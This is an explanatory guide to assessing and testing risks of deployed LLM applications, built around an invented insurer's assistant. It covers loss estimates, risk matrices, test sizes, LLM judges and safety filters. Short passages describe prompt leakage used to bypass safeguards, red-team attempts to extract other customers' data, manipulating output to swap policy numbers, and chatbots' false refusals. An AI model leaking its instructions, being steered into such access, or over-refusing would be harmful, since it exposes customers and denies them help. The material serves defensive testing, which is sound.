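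van der Meulen and colleagues divide these risks by where they originate. Embedded risks come with the technology, such as flaws in training data or an update that changes the model's behaviour. The deployer cannot remove them, but it can choose suppliers carefully and require notice of changes. Enacted risks follow from the deployer's own decisions, for example about prompts, permissions and human review. One of these is "autonomy creep", where an organisation hands an agent one small task after another without reconsidering who oversees the whole. Because the map rests on executives' accounts, it is better at showing where to look than at showing how often each failure happens.

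A team that works through every component will produce a long list. One way to narrow it is to start from a full catalogue and cross out what does not apply. NIST's twelve risks are a short catalogue. The MIT AI Risk Repository, which Joshi and colleagues recommend as a reference for sorting risks, classifies them by cause and by domain. A catalogue can alert the team to failures that none of its members have experienced. However, the team spends much of its time on risks that hardly concern it, and may end up with entries as vague as "hallucination".

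The other way is to list the people affected, ask what would hurt them, and work backwards to the failure. At the insurer, a policyholder might pay for a repair that the policy covers, an injured person might never reach a human, and a customer's claim history might appear in a stranger's chat. Each harm has a few specific causes. For example, the policyholder could have received a hallucinated exclusion or an accurate quotation from last year's wording. This list is short and easy to rate, but it depends on the team's imagination and can miss failures that first hurt the insurer. MIT CISR gives the example of prompt leakage, in which users get a system to reveal its hidden instructions and attackers use them to get around its safeguards.

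When a system's purpose and users are known, it is better to start from harm and then use a catalogue to check for omissions. A company that sells a general-purpose tool to thousands of unknown customers has more reason to start from the catalogue, because it cannot easily say who will be affected. In either case, each entry should name a cause, an event and a consequence, so that a team can estimate how often the event happens and what it costs. For example: "Because last year's wording is still in the document store, the assistant tells a customer that the policy excludes burst pipes, and the customer pays for the repair."

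### Estimating the loss in money

Suppose the insurer's assistant gives 10,000 answers a day and 2% of them are wrong. Customers act on 5% of the wrong answers and lose $200 each time.

10,000 × 0.02 × 0.05 × $200 = $2,000 a day

This comes to about $730,000 a year. It is an estimate of inherent risk, the risk before controls. The insurer can count the answers in its logs, but the other three numbers are guesses.

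| Change to the guesses | Loss per day |
|---|---|
| None | $2,000 |
| 4% of answers are wrong | $4,000 |
| Customers act on 10% of wrong answers | $4,000 |
| Each mistake costs $400 | $4,000 |
| All three guesses double | $16,000 |
| All three guesses halve | $250 |

Doubling any one guess doubles the result, so the insurer gains most by improving whichever guess is least certain. The error rate is the easiest to measure. By grading about 3,000 randomly chosen replies, the insurer could normally estimate a rate near 2% to within half a percentage point. Finding out how many customers act on a wrong answer is harder, because the insurer has to contact them and ask.

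Multiplying averages can also give the wrong total when the estimates are related. Suppose half of the 200 wrong answers each day concern minor matters such as opening hours, and customers act on 1% of these and lose $20 each time. The other half concern cover, and customers act on 9% of these and lose $380 each time. The averages are still 5% and $200, which give a daily loss of $2,000, but the actual loss is $3,440 because customers are more likely to act on the expensive mistakes. Estimating the loss separately for each kind of question avoids this error.

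An average can also hide rare, large losses. If 199 of every 200 customers who act on a wrong answer lose nothing and one loses $40,000, the average loss is $200. With ten such customers a day, one would lose $40,000 about every 20 days. The insurer should record the worst plausible loss next to the average, and who bears it, because a customer's loss may never appear in the insurer's accounts.

### The likelihood-by-impact matrix

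Most organisations score each risk's likelihood and impact from 1 to 5, multiply the two scores, and place the result in a coloured grid that runs from green to red. The grid is quick to fill in and easy to show to a board, but it can rank risks in the wrong order.

| Risk | Chance in a year | Loss | Score | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large leak of customer data | 1% | $10 million | 1 × 5 = 5 | $100,000 |
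| Wave of mistaken claims | 30% | $100,000 | 3 × 3 = 9 | $30,000 |

The matrix ranks the mistaken claims above the leak, although the leak's expected loss is more than three times as large. This happens because the scores compress the differences between the risks. The leak would cost 100 times as much as the mistaken claims, but its impact score is only 1.67 times as high (5 versus 3).

Krisper (2021), in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales*, explains that such scores are ordinal, meaning that they show order but not distance. A 4 is worse than a 2 but not necessarily twice as bad, so multiplying the scores has no defined meaning. He repeats an example by the risk analyst Anthony Cox, which applies an American military standard to two fuel leaks. One leak spills an ounce five times an hour, and the other spills ten pounds once a week. Both arguably get the highest frequency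 rating, but each one-ounce spill counts as negligible, so the first leak is rated a medium risk and the second a high one. Yet the first leak loses 52.5 pounds a week, over five times as much as the second.

An organisation that wants to keep single-digit scores can reduce this problem by making each step on both scales a tenfold increase and adding the scores. If probabilities of 1%, 10% and 100% score 1, 2 and 3, and losses of $100,000, $1 million and $10 million score 3, 4 and 5, the leak gets 1 + 5 = 6. The mistaken claims get 2 + 3 = 5, since 30% is closest to 10% on this scale. Rounding can still put risks of similar size in the wrong order.

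Krisper recommends replacing the matrix with a simulation that takes a range for each input and calculates the result many times. Suppose the insurer is 90% sure that each of its three guesses is right to within a factor of two, with overestimates as likely as underestimates and the errors independent of each other. If its uncertainty follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, about 90% of simulated results fall between $600 and $6,600 a day, and about one in ten exceeds $5,000. This range is much narrower than $250 to $16,000 because all three guesses are unlikely to be far off in the same direction. The results still depend on how well people choose the input ranges.

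### How far ratings depend on the rater

The arithmetic matters less if people cannot agree on the scores. *Making AI Risk Assessment More Objective* (Murphy and Matthews, 2026) argues that organisations' AI risk ratings rest mainly on subjective judgement. Assessors usually receive broad guidance on likelihood and impact, then rely on intuition and what they know about the use case. The paper uses psychological research to explain why the ratings tend to be too low. People expect their own projects to go well, stick close to the first number they hear, and give too much weight to incidents they remember easily. A high rating may also delay a launch or require spending on controls, so the team doing the rating has a reason to keep it low.

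The two researchers propose replacing the broad questions with 64 observable factors in seven categories, such as data risks and third-party risks. An assessor would judge the likelihood of a bias incident by checking whether anyone has tested for bias, whether the application is new, how diverse the affected population is, and whether incidents have happened before. Separate factors cover impact, including the number of people affected and how hard the damage would be to repair.

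As a rule of thumb, the answers convert into a rating that starts at 1 and can rise by one point for each relevant factor. The risk that the insurer's assistant exposes sensitive data has at least three impact factors (many users, very sensitive data and very valuable data), so its impact rating is at least 4. An auditor can check each factor against evidence, which is much harder when a workshop has recorded only the number 4.

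Murphy and Matthews also suggest an overall formula, in which each component has a rating from 1 to 5:

risk = likelihood × impact × (1 − control effectiveness ÷ 5)

This part of the proposal is weaker because it multiplies ordinal scores, so Krisper's objection applies. It also gives strange results at both ends of the scale, since the worst possible control rating still reduces the risk by 20% and the best reduces it to zero. The rule of thumb is limited too, because four factors are enough to reach the maximum rating and someone still has to decide how many users count as "many". The researchers want assessors to adjust the result using their judgement, and acknowledge that nobody has yet tested whether the framework improves assessments or reduces incidents.

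Studies of agreement between raters give the basic idea some indirect support. Agreement was very low when experts judged harm in general terms. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists rated 360 AI-generated answers to mental health questions after a 90-minute session to align their use of the scales. Only about 16% of the variation in scores for likelihood of harm, and 19% for severity, reflected differences between the answers. The rest came from disagreement and measurement error. The psychiatrists disagreed most on some of the most dangerous topics, including suicide. Interviews suggested that they held different but coherent views of what a good answer is, which more training would probably not have changed.

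The likelihood and severity scores also had a correlation of 0.914, close to the maximum of 1. The psychiatrists seem to have formed one overall impression of danger and used it for both scores. If the same happens in a company's risk workshop, the second axis of the matrix adds little information, and multiplying the two scores only exaggerates the overall impression.

Raters agreed more often when they had specific evidence to inspect. In *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (Huang, Halak and Kang, 2026), two assessors scored 15 security controls in each of two open-source AI projects from 0 to 3. They gave the same score in 60% of the 30 cases and came within one level in 96.7%, though two people choosing scores at random would come that close 62.5% of the time. They disagreed mostly where a project's documents described a control but no file showed it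 working. The insurer could expect similar disputes over a written policy saying that claims handlers "review all claims", unless it also has the approval records.

Of the three studies, agreement was highest in the one that calculated severity from raters' answers to a fixed rubric instead of asking them to choose a level. In *Beyond the Mandate* (2026), a security analysis of a payment protocol for AI agents, eight outside participants answered the rubric's questions, and the calculated severity matched the original rater's in 111 of 120 cases. The ratings could still be wrong, since a flawed rubric can lead everybody to the same wrong answer. The studies also differ in subject and in how they measure agreement, so the rubric may not fully explain the higher agreement.

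### The case for rough ratings

Scores can be useful even when they are inconsistent. Security teams commonly rate software flaws with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which calculates a severity from 0 to 10. In *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies*, Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues (2023) surveyed 196 CVSS users and asked 59 of them to rate the same flaws again nine months later. Of those 59, 68% gave different severity ratings the second time. In the survey, 85% of evaluators called the system inconsistent, yet 80% found it useful.

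Rough risk ratings can be useful for deciding which AI systems to examine first. An organisation with 100 systems cannot study each in detail, and a rating that takes five minutes will usually distinguish a tool that corrects spelling from one that refuses insurance claims. If the rating is wrong by one level, the organisation may examine two systems in the wrong order, which it can correct later. Rating systems also requires somebody to write down a view that others can challenge. However, rough ratings are a poor basis for choosing between two serious risks or deciding how much to spend on a control. For those decisions, the organisation needs estimates in money, even if the ranges are wide.

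### Assigning a tier

The final step is to convert the ratings into tiers and have a governance council or similar body approve them. Tiers work best with triggers that an outsider can check. A team that wants to launch quickly can argue a likelihood score down from 4 to 3, but it cannot easily deny that its system reads customers' medical records. The insurer might use these tiers, invented for illustration, and place each use in the highest one whose trigger it meets.

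| Tier | Trigger | What the insurer requires |
|---|---|---|
| Low | None of the triggers below | An inventory entry and a yearly review |
| Medium | Customers see the output, or the system reads personal data | A named owner, behaviour tests before launch, and an estimate of losses in money |
| High | The system can pay, refuse or cancel something, or its expected loss exceeds $1,000 a day | All of the above, plus an independent review before launch |

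If the triggers are too strict, nearly every system ends up in the top tier, and the tiers no longer help set priorities. Huang and colleagues had this problem with a rule under which one weak control cancelled out the strong ones. All five projects they assessed received the maximum risk score, and improving some of the controls did not change the scores. They suggest trying the rules on a few typical projects first and loosening them if most results reach the maximum.

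Organisations should also reassess a system's tier when its use changes, such as when it gains a new tool, data source or group of users. Otherwise, autonomy creep can turn a medium-tier assistant into a high-tier one without any formal decision.

The insurer's assistant talks to customers and reads personal data but cannot pay or refuse a claim, so its functions alone would put it in the medium tier. The estimated loss of $2,000 a day moves it to the high tier. The estimate is uncertain, but about 83% of the simulated results are above the $1,000 limit, so the insurer can assign the high tier now and refine the estimate once it has measured the error rate.

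## Testing how the application behaves

The insurer has set limits for its assistant's behaviour, but the error rate of 2% is still a guess, which testing replaces with a measurement. According to the AI Verify Foundation, designing a test involves four choices: the risk to test for, the metric used to measure it, the data to put into the application, and the evaluator that grades its output.

### Singapore's pilot and its successor

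The Foundation's Global AI Assurance Pilot, which began in February 2025, shows how organisations make these choices in practice. The 17 deployers included banks, a hospital and an airport. Deciding what to test took much of the time, so most testers ran only a few hundred test cases. Many pairs of deployers and testers needed 50 to 100 hours of work over two to four weeks.

The pilot is good evidence of how people test, but it contains no figures on how often the applications failed or how many failures the tests missed, because the organisers chose not to ask for the test results.

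The Global AI Assurance Sandbox, a permanent programme, followed on July 7, 2025. By May 2026 it had supported tests of 30 applications from 14 sectors, according to the AI Verify Foundation (2026). The latest 13 cases include a hospital chatbot that answers junior doctors' questions about treatment guidelines, a set of accounting agents and a chatbot that gives children emotional support. The foundation's *Case Study Compendium* (2026) summarises each case on one page.

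These case studies are best read as examples of method. The AI Verify Foundation tells applicants that the deployer and the tester choose each other through commercial discussions and write the case study together. Neither therefore has much reason to dwell on an embarrassing result. OECD's *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2026) adds that taking part does not bring regulatory approval. In May 2026, Singapore announced a programme to accredit testing firms.

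### Choosing the risk and the metric

Deployers in the pilot worried most about inaccurate or incomplete answers, followed by breaches of industry rules and unsafe content. Some also tested whether their application was too cautious. Changi Airport measured its chatbot's false refusals, meaning the share of refused requests that the chatbot should have answered. Because a chatbot can avoid hallucinating by refusing every question, this measure is useful alongside any measure of accuracy.

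Metrics with the same name can measure different things. The AI Verify Foundation gives the example of "faithfulness", which can mean that the source documents support an answer or only that they do not contradict it. If the insurer's assistant promises a repair within ten days and no policy document mentions repair times, the answer fails under the first definition but passes under the second. The insurer needs the first definition because its limit requires the policy wording to support what the assistant states about cover.

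An average can also hide an error in the detail that matters most. In a summary of a colonoscopy report, a wrong number of polyps may make the whole summary useless, even if everything else is right. A reply from the insurer's assistant could contain nine correct details and the wrong excess. It would score 90%, but the customer would still budget for the wrong amount, so the excess needs its own metric.

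Accuracy also depends on whether it is measured per statement or per reply. If 98% of statements are correct and a typical reply contains five, only about 90% of replies are free of errors (0.98⁵), assuming errors are independent.

### Choosing the test data

Testers have four main sources of test data, which suit different risks.

| Test data | When it fits | Use at the insurer (invented) |
|---|---|---|
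| Benchmark: a standard set of prompts with expected answers or grading rules | Risks that many applications share, such as toxic content | A public set of harmful requests |
| Use-specific test set: fixed prompts written for one application | Accuracy on the organisation's own documents | Questions about the excess, with answers from the policies |
| Simulated edge cases: unusual but honest situations, which people devise and software multiplies | Rare situations that ordinary questions miss | A customer with two homes whose cover changed yesterday |
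| Adversarial testing, or red-teaming: a person or another model tries to make the application fail | Deliberate misuse, and attacks that develop over several messages | A fraudster tries to open a claim under somebody else's policy |

The insurer can learn almost nothing about its assistant's accuracy from a public benchmark, because no benchmark contains the insurer's policies. Public benchmarks are more useful for content safety, where the insurer can compare its assistant with other systems. A fixed test set covers only the problems that its writers expected, so IMDA's *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026), voluntary guidance from the Singapore regulator that owns the Foundation, recommends adding red-teaming when rare failures would be serious.

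Suitable test data is hard to find or generate. Participants named this as a challenge in 13 of the pilot's 17 cases, more often than any other difficulty. Changi General Hospital had historical patient records, but people had to annotate them again before software could use them for tests. Other applications do not store enough detail about their past answers, or store it with personal data that someone must first remove.

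Many testers therefore generated test data. Verify AI used a language model to write questions from the document behind a road safety chatbot. This is quick, but questions written this way tend to use the document's vocabulary and usually have answers in it. An insurance customer might instead write "kitchen flooded, whats my excess" and not know which policy applies. IMDA suggests varying the wording, adding spelling mistakes and imitating different kinds of users. To test an anti-money-laundering assistant, Resaro started with 100 ordinary queries and then introduced missing values and numerical and logical errors.

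To estimate how often customers get wrong answers, the insurer should draw questions at random from the logs of its 10,000 daily customer conversations. It should report results on edge cases and attacks separately, because the error rate from a test set made up half of unusual questions wouldn't reflect what customers typically experience.

### How many tests it takes to see a failure

IMDA recommends at least 30 to 50 prompts for a narrow topic and 100 to 200 for a wider one. Rare failures may take more prompts to find.

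Suppose a failure occurs in a share *p* of replies. One test misses it with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* independent tests all miss it with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A tester who wants to see at least one failure with confidence *C* needs this probability to be no higher than 1 − *C*. Taking logarithms gives the number of tests:

n = ln(1 − C) ÷ ln(1 − p)

| Failure rate | Tests for 95% confidence | Tests for 99% confidence |
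|---|---|---|
| 2% | 149 | 228 |
| 1% | 299 | 459 |
| 0.5% | 598 | 919 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 46,050 |

Dividing 3 by the failure rate gives roughly the number of prompts needed for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. A set of 200 prompts would usually reveal a failure that occurs in 2% of replies, but it has only a 63% chance of revealing one that occurs in 0.5%.

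It takes about 92,100 prompts for each category of risk to have a 99.99% chance of catching a failure that occurs 0.01% of the time. The pilot report wrongly gives the number as 10,000, both in a guest article by Safeer Mohiuddin of the testing firm Guardrails AI and in an IMDA footnote. In 10,000 prompts, such a failure would appear once on average, but the chance of seeing it at least once is only 63% (1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰).

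The formula also works in reverse. If the insurer tests 598 random replies that mention the excess and finds no errors, it can be 95% confident that the error rate is below its limit of 0.5%. A test that allows one error needs about 950 replies. An assistant with a true error rate of 0.4% meets the limit but has only a 9% chance of answering 598 questions without a mistake. To pass reliably, the assistant has to be much better than the limit, or the insurer has to use a much larger sample and allow more errors.

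Testing cannot prove that a failure will never happen. If 2,995 attempts to obtain another customer's data all fail, the true success rate of such attempts could still be close to 0.1%. The insurer therefore also has to rely on the access rights it has set to prevent this.

The calculation assumes that the evaluator detects every failure. If it detects only 80% of them, a failure rate of 0.5% appears as 0.4%, and the number of tests needed for 95% confidence rises from 598 to 748.

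### Why a single try misleads

The formula also assumes independent tests. Asking the same question ten times does not count as ten independent tests, because an assistant that misunderstands the question may get it wrong every time. But asking it only once can miss an answer that changes from one run to the next. Good testing therefore needs many different questions, each asked more than once.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured how much repetition matters. It tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions came in 136 families of four similar questions, and each model answered every question six times.

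If a model gets *c* of its six answers right, its single-try score for that question is *c* ÷ 6. The researchers also calculated the chance that four answers drawn from the six would all be right:

C(c, 4) ÷ C(6, 4)

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. A model with five right answers out of six has a single-try score of 83%, but the chance that four answers chosen from those six are all right is 5 ÷ 15, or 33%. Multiplying these chances for the four questions in a family gives the chance that all 16 answers are right.

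| Model | Right on a single try | Right four times out of four | All 16 answers in a family right |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 93.8% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 91.5% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 87.8% | 63.0% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 74.8% | 60.9% | 25.6% |

Claude Opus 5.5 is 6.6 percentage points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on a single try and 29.4 points behind when all 16 answers have to be right.

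Models get some questions wrong every time and others only sometimes, and these scores reflect both problems. If GPT-6.2 Astra's errors were spread evenly and at random, it would get all 16 answers right only about 70% of the time. It does much better because its errors are concentrated in a few questions that it almost always gets wrong. Averaged over the 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model never answered correctly and half from questions it sometimes answered correctly. Repeating a question reveals only the inconsistent errors.

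Asking several similar questions helps testers find failures. Among the 12 best models, 61% to 85% of the four-question groups with any failure had only one problem question, and the model answered the other three correctly every time. A tester who tried just one question from such a group would probably have missed the problem.

The insurer should not expect the same error rates, because Kelly and colleagues selected questions that at least one model had failed. Misread images also accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and the models had no access to documents or tools. But the earlier study of a deployed documentation assistant found a similar pattern in text.

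Suppose the insurer takes 300 questions from its logs, words each in three ways and asks each version three times. This produces 2,700 replies, but it is safer to count them as 300 tests in the sample-size formula. The insurer can then report the share of replies that were right and the share of questions that the assistant got right all nine times, which shows how many topics the insurer still has to fix.

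### Choosing the evaluator

Ordinary code is the cheapest way to evaluate outputs and gives the same result every time, but it handles paraphrase poorly. Experts can judge nuance, but they are slow and expensive. An LLM judge, a language model that grades another system's outputs, can assess thousands of free-text answers against written criteria. Smaller models trained for a single grading task are cheaper at scale but less flexible.

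Most testers in the pilot combined LLM judges with human reviewers. The AI Verify Foundation counts 14 cases with LLM judges and 13 with human review in its text, but its table reverses these figures. Most testers who used LLM judges calibrated them extensively by comparing the judges' grades with people's and adjusting the judges' instructions. PwC, one of the testers, warned that a judge could favour answers from its own family of models, though PwC had not seen this in its own tests.

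One case shows how testers can rely less on language models as judges. Changi General Hospital's application reads medical reports, extracts the key facts and recommends follow-up checks according to medical guidelines. The obvious test compares its final summary with an expert-approved one, using a language model to score the match. The testing firm Softserve added two tests of the intermediate steps. One compared the extracted facts with an expert-verified list. The other ran those facts through the guideline's decision tree, a fixed series of if-then rules, and compared the result with the application's recommendation.

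Both extra tests used ordinary Python scripts, because checking whether a number of polyps matches the expert's list requires no judgement. The tests also help to locate faults. If the facts are right but the recommendation is wrong, the problem lies in how the application applies the guideline. Testing intermediate steps takes more work and requires access to the application's internals, so the Foundation considers it most suitable for high-stakes uses.

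Such tests can also find faults behind correct answers. IMDA points out that an application may answer correctly even though its search returned irrelevant documents. For example, the insurer's assistant might take the excess from last year's policy wording and still be right because the figure had not changed. A script that checks the date of the retrieved document would catch this fault, which a test of the final answer would miss.

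### How an LLM judge distorts a failure rate

A judge can miss bad answers and wrongly flag good ones. When most answers are good, false alarms can outnumber real failures.

Suppose 4% of a chatbot's answers are bad. The judge catches 80% of the bad answers and wrongly flags 5% of the good ones.

0.04 × 0.80 + 0.96 × 0.05 = 0.032 + 0.048 = 0.08

The judge flags 8% of the answers as bad, twice the true rate, and 60% of the answers it flags are actually fine. Whether it overestimates or underestimates the rate of bad answers depends on how good the chatbot is.

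| True share of bad answers | Share the judge reports |
|---|---|
| 0% | 5% |
| 2% | 6.5% |
| 4% | 8% |
| 20% | 20% |
| 40% | 35% |

This judge makes good chatbots look worse than they are and bad ones look better. It also understates progress. If a team halves its chatbot's true error rate from 4% to 2%, the reported rate falls only from 8% to 6.5%.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, correct the figure with a method that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for imperfect tests. For bad answers, the correction is:

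true rate = (reported rate − false-alarm rate) ÷ (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

In the example, (0.08 − 0.05) ÷ (0.80 − 0.05) gives 0.04, the true rate. To find the detection and false-alarm rates, people and the judge have to grade the same set of answers.

When failures are rare, a small error in the estimate of the judge's false-alarm rate has a large effect on the corrected failure rate. If the judge wrongly flags 5% of good answers but the tester assumes 4%, the corrected rate is 5.3%. If the tester assumes 6%, it is 2.7%. Lee and colleagues therefore calculate a confidence interval that accounts for uncertainty about both the judge and the sample.

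Suppose the judge grades 10,000 answers, and people also grade a random 2,000 of them. The corrected estimate of the failure rate has a 95% interval of roughly 2.5% to 5.5%. The 2,000 human grades alone would give a narrower interval, about 3.1% to 4.9%, so the correction adds nothing in this case. Whether it is more precise than human grading alone depends on the judge's error rates and the true failure rate. Other methods start from the human grades and use the judge's grades only to refine the estimate.

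The judge is still useful for finding failures. Of the 10,000 answers, 400 are bad, and the judge flags 800 answers, including 320 of the bad ones. A reviewer who reads only flagged answers will find that two in five are bad, compared with about one in 25 when reading at random.

### When the correction fails

Human grading is expensive, so a deployer may want to measure the judge's error rates once and reuse them for each new version of its application. Lee and colleagues show that their correction still works when the mix of good and bad answers changes, provided that the judge's error rates stay the same. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) shows what can happen when those rates change.

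Suppose the insurer's new version writes longer replies, and the judge now wrongly flags 8% of the good ones. The true failure rate is still 4%, but the judge reports 10.9%. Correcting that figure with the judge's old error rates gives 7.8%, so the insurer would conclude that the new version makes nearly twice as many mistakes as the old one.

Fiedler found a real example in biology questions from a public benchmark. He measured a judge's quality using Youden's J, which is its detection rate minus its false-alarm rate. A perfect judge scores 1, a judge no better than chance scores 0, and the judge in the example above scores 0.75. On biology answers, the judge Mistral Large scored 0.38 when grading one model and 0.09 when grading another. When he compared the two models, applying the same correction to both could produce a confident result that ranked the worse model higher.

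Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model, with a confidence interval, before trusting a corrected comparison. The insurer should therefore have people grade a fresh sample after any change that affects how replies read. If J is low, the insurer should find a better judge or have people grade the replies instead, because the correction divides by J, and dividing by a small number magnifies any error in the inputs.

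### How reliable judges are in practice

Studies often report how frequently a judge and a person agree, but this number can mislead. If 96% of answers are good, a useless judge that approves everything agrees with a perfect human grader 96% of the time. The judge from the earlier example agrees only 94.4% of the time, although it catches most of the bad answers.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement expected from chance:

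κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

The judge that approves everything has a kappa of 0, and the more useful one has about 0.51, where 1 means perfect agreement.

In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 judges on three benchmarks, collecting about 541,000 judgments. On MT-Bench, where people chose the better of two answers, a judge with 85% agreement had a kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, of only about 0.48. Chance may not explain the whole gap. The 85% excludes pairs that people rated as ties, and correcting it using the researchers' chance baseline of one in three would lower it only to about 0.78.

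The judges did better on questions with objectively correct answers. On JudgeBench, which includes mathematics and coding, Claude Opus 4.6 reached a kappa of 0.875, while no judge exceeded 0.511 on MT-Bench. The choice of judge also mattered more on these questions. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth on MT-Bench but 20th on JudgeBench, where its kappa was 0.283.

A consistent judge can still be biased. Qwen 3 8B almost always repeated its own verdicts, with a reliability of 0.992 out of 1, but it chose the answer in one of the two positions about 69% of the time, when an unbiased judge would have done so 50% of the time. Norman and colleagues recommend showing each pair of answers in both orders, repeating the test at least three times and checking the judge on at least two kinds of benchmark. They found little preference for longer answers, a bias that earlier studies had reported. They had switched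 off the models' step-by-step reasoning, so judges that use it may perform differently.

Two studies from August 2026 also suggest that a clear criterion helps when a model grades answers. In *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol used three categories to grade factual recall in answers from four models. It agreed with human graders on 90% to 93% of answers, with a kappa between 0.815 and 0.877, and ranked the models in the same order as they did. Its grading was slightly generous, with more answers marked as complete than in the human grading for all four models.

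Grading legal reasoning was much harder. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), three AI judges agreed with one another on comprehensiveness far more than three human annotators did (0.41 versus 0.09, where 1 is perfect agreement). Each judge's scores correlated only weakly with the average human score (between 0.16 and 0.33). The judges seem to have shared a standard that the annotators did not, but the annotators agreed so little that their average is also an unreliable reference. An organisation in this position should define "comprehensive" more precisely before it tries a different judge.

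The insurer's task is closest to the one in *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues, 2026), where Claude 3.5 Sonnet judged whether source documents supported an answer. It flagged 82% of unsupported answers, and 60% of its flags were correct. Its F1 score, which combines these two measures, fell from 0.71 on short documents to 0.62 on long ones. The model dates from 2024, and newer ones may do better.

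The 60% would not apply to the insurer even if the judge performed equally well there. About 35% of the answers in that test were unsupported, so the results imply that the judge wrongly flagged roughly 29% of the supported ones. If only 2% of the insurer's answers were unsupported, about 5% of the alarms would be right.

Human grades contain errors too. Chen and colleagues trained 18 annotators in two rounds, after which a single annotator was right about 77% of the time and two who agreed were right 89% of the time. The correction for LLM judges assumes the human grades are correct, so the insurer should have at least two people grade each answer in its calibration set and settle their disagreements.

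### The insurer's test plan

The insurer can now choose a metric, data and an evaluator for each limit. Code can do most of the grading. Only two of the five tests need people, and an LLM judge is optional. The details of this example are invented.

| Limit | Metric | Test data | Evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct excess in at least 99.5% of replies that mention it | Share of replies with the right figure | 950 random questions from the logs, with at most one error allowed | Code compares the figure with the policy database |
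| Policy wording supports at least 98% of statements about cover | Share of statements that the wording in force supports | 3,000 statements, each from a different random reply | Two people grade each statement, and an LLM judge searches other replies for further errors |
| Every reported injury goes to a person | Number of missed reports | 3,000 simulated reports in varied wording, some with the injury mentioned late in the conversation | Code checks the log for the transfer |
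| No reply reveals another customer's data | Number of leaks | Adversarial attempts to obtain the records of made-up customers | Code searches the replies for details from those records |
| At most 1 in 200 opened claims is a duplicate or a mistake | Share of opened claims | 950 simulated conversations that end in a claim, some with slow claims software | Code counts duplicates, and a claims handler looks for mistakes |

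## Reducing risks and measuring what remains

Suppose the insurer's tests confirm that 2% of its assistant's answers are wrong, and these errors cost customers an estimated $2,000 a day. The insurer can avoid this risk, reduce it, transfer it or accept it, and these responses differ in who bears the loss.

| Response | Example at the insurer (invented) | Who carries the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid | The assistant stops answering questions about injuries and passes them to a person | Nobody loses through the assistant, but the insurer pays for staff, who also make mistakes |
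| Reduce | A filter checks answers about cover before customers see them | The same people as before, but less often |
| Transfer | A liability policy or a supplier pays for some losses | The other company up to an agreed limit, and the insurer above it |
| Accept | The insurer tolerates occasional wrong opening hours | The customer who makes a wasted trip, unless the insurer compensates them |

Accepting a risk can mean accepting it on somebody else's behalf. If a manager accepts that customers will lose $2,000 a day, none of that money comes out of the manager's budget. The manager should therefore record in the decision whether the insurer will compensate those customers.

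### Technical controls, from strongest to weakest

| Control | What it stops | What it lets through | How an auditor tests it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing a capability: the assistant cannot pay claims | Any payment by the assistant, whatever the model writes | The same result by another route, such as small claims that the software pays automatically once opened | Attempts a payment with the assistant's credentials in a test copy of the system |
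| Limiting access rights and tools: it can open claims only for the logged-in customer | Access to other customers' records and policies | Misuse within those rights, such as a false claim on the customer's own policy | Logs in as one made-up customer and requests another's data directly from the claims software, bypassing the model |
| Restricting retrieval: the search covers only wording that applies to the customer | Quotations from outdated or unrelated policies | Misreadings of the right policy | Adds a marked document that the search should never return, then asks questions that match it |
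| Requiring sources: every statement about cover cites a passage | Statements with no document behind them | Citations that do not support the statement, and omissions | Reads a sample of cited passages, and asks questions that the documents cannot answer |
| Filtering inputs and outputs | Attacks and bad answers that the filter recognises | Those it does not recognise | Runs known good and bad examples through the filter and counts both kinds of error |
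| Warning users | Some reliance on wrong answers | Every wrong answer | Compares what customers do with and without the warning |

The first three controls are the strongest because ordinary software can enforce them whatever the model writes. A line in the system prompt that forbids payments is much weaker, because the model may not follow it. The same applies to access rights. The claims software should take the customer's identity from the login, because if the model fills in the policy number, a user could manipulate its output to include somebody else's.

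Restricting retrieval can also cause errors. If a pipe burst last December, the claim usually falls under the policy wording in force at that time, so a search limited to this year's documents would return the wrong version. The insurer has to filter by the date of the damage.

COSO suggests displaying a warning when nobody has verified an output. If a warning reduced the share of customers who act on wrong answers from 5% to 4%, it would save them $400 a day. But a warning on every reply doesn't show which replies are wrong, and customers who could easily check their excess would have less reason to ask.

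### How well filters work

Most commercial and open filters screen for harmful content or attacks. *BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026) compared 33 such systems, including general-purpose models prompted to act as filters. The results below come from 1,100 harmful and 300 harmless requests.

| Filter | Harmful requests missed | Harmless requests blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B, strict setting | 5.1% | 0.0% |
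| gpt-oss-120b, a general-purpose model | 6.5% | 0.3% |
| Lakera Guard, default setting | 10.4% | 20.3% |
| OpenAI omni-moderation | 25.9% | 2.3% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 29.6% | 2.0% |
| ShieldGemma-2B | 81.7% | 0.0% |

These figures probably overstate the filters' accuracy, because the researchers left out borderline requests. With only 300 harmless requests, the 95% interval for a result of 0.0% extends to 1.3%, which could mean about 130 blocked customers a day at the insurer. Results also depend on a filter's settings. On its looser setting, Qwen3Guard missed 17.7% of harmful requests.

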